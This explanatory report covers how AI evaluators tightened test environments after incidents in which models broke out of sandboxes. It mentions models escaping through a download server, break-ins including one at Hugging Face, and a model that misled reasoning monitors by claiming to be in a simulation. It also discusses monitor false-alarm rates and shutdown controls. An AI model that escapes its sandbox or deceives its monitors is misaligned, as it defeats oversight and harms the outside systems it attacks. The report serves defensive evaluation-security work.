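UK AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs as they happen and reassessed how it designs tests. Staff now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Semafor reported that Irregular went further and cut off access entirely. Irregular also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching domain after the first check.

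Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. A compromise is to allow only approved downloads, which would have met UK AISI's stated need for tools. But OpenAI had an arrangement of this kind, and its models broke out through the download server. Restricted access therefore still needs monitoring and a reliable way to stop the test.

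Monitoring is difficult because the model is supposed to hack. If one run in 10,000 went out of bounds, and a monitor caught 99 per cent of those runs but also flagged 1 per cent of the others, staff would have to examine about 100 false alarms for each real one. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled. Monitors of this kind that Anthropic tried on the Mythos 5 incident were misled by the model's claim that it was in a simulation, but new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A simpler check might have been enough in Irregular's tests. The models were supposed to be offline, so any connection to an outside address was a sign that something had gone wrong.

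*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November, recommends that testers begin with a threat model of how the agent itself could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends issuing credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which fits what Järviniemi and colleagues found.

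Developers are also changing their arrangements with outsiders. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of a test, approves internet access, sets conditions for stopping and learns of incidents. These rules are voluntary, like the American government's testing framework. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop best practice without imposing requirements on developers.

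### One tester for several developers

When four developers rely on the same firm, one mistake can affect them all. Suppose any testing firm has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious configuration error in a given year. With four separate firms, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 34 per cent. With one shared firm, it is 10 per cent, but an error affects all four. The expected number of affected developers is 0.4 in both cases, but the shared firm's failure is also worse because all four may lose their tester at once.

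Sharing a test environment also has advantages, because a firm can compare several models fairly and has only one environment to repair after a mistake. Developers could keep these benefits and reduce the risk by having a second firm inspect the environment before the first run and check whether it can reach the internet.

A shared tester can also warn all its customers as soon as one of them finds a problem, if its contracts allow. If somebody had noticed Anthropic's January incident at the time and warned the others, Irregular might have closed the connection before the break-ins in May. Irregular told the developers in late July but delayed its own public account until they had all published theirs, so other testing organisations had to work out the problem from separate announcements over seven weeks.

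A prompt public warning helps only if other testers act on it. UK AISI left internet access open when it began its evaluation, four days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in.
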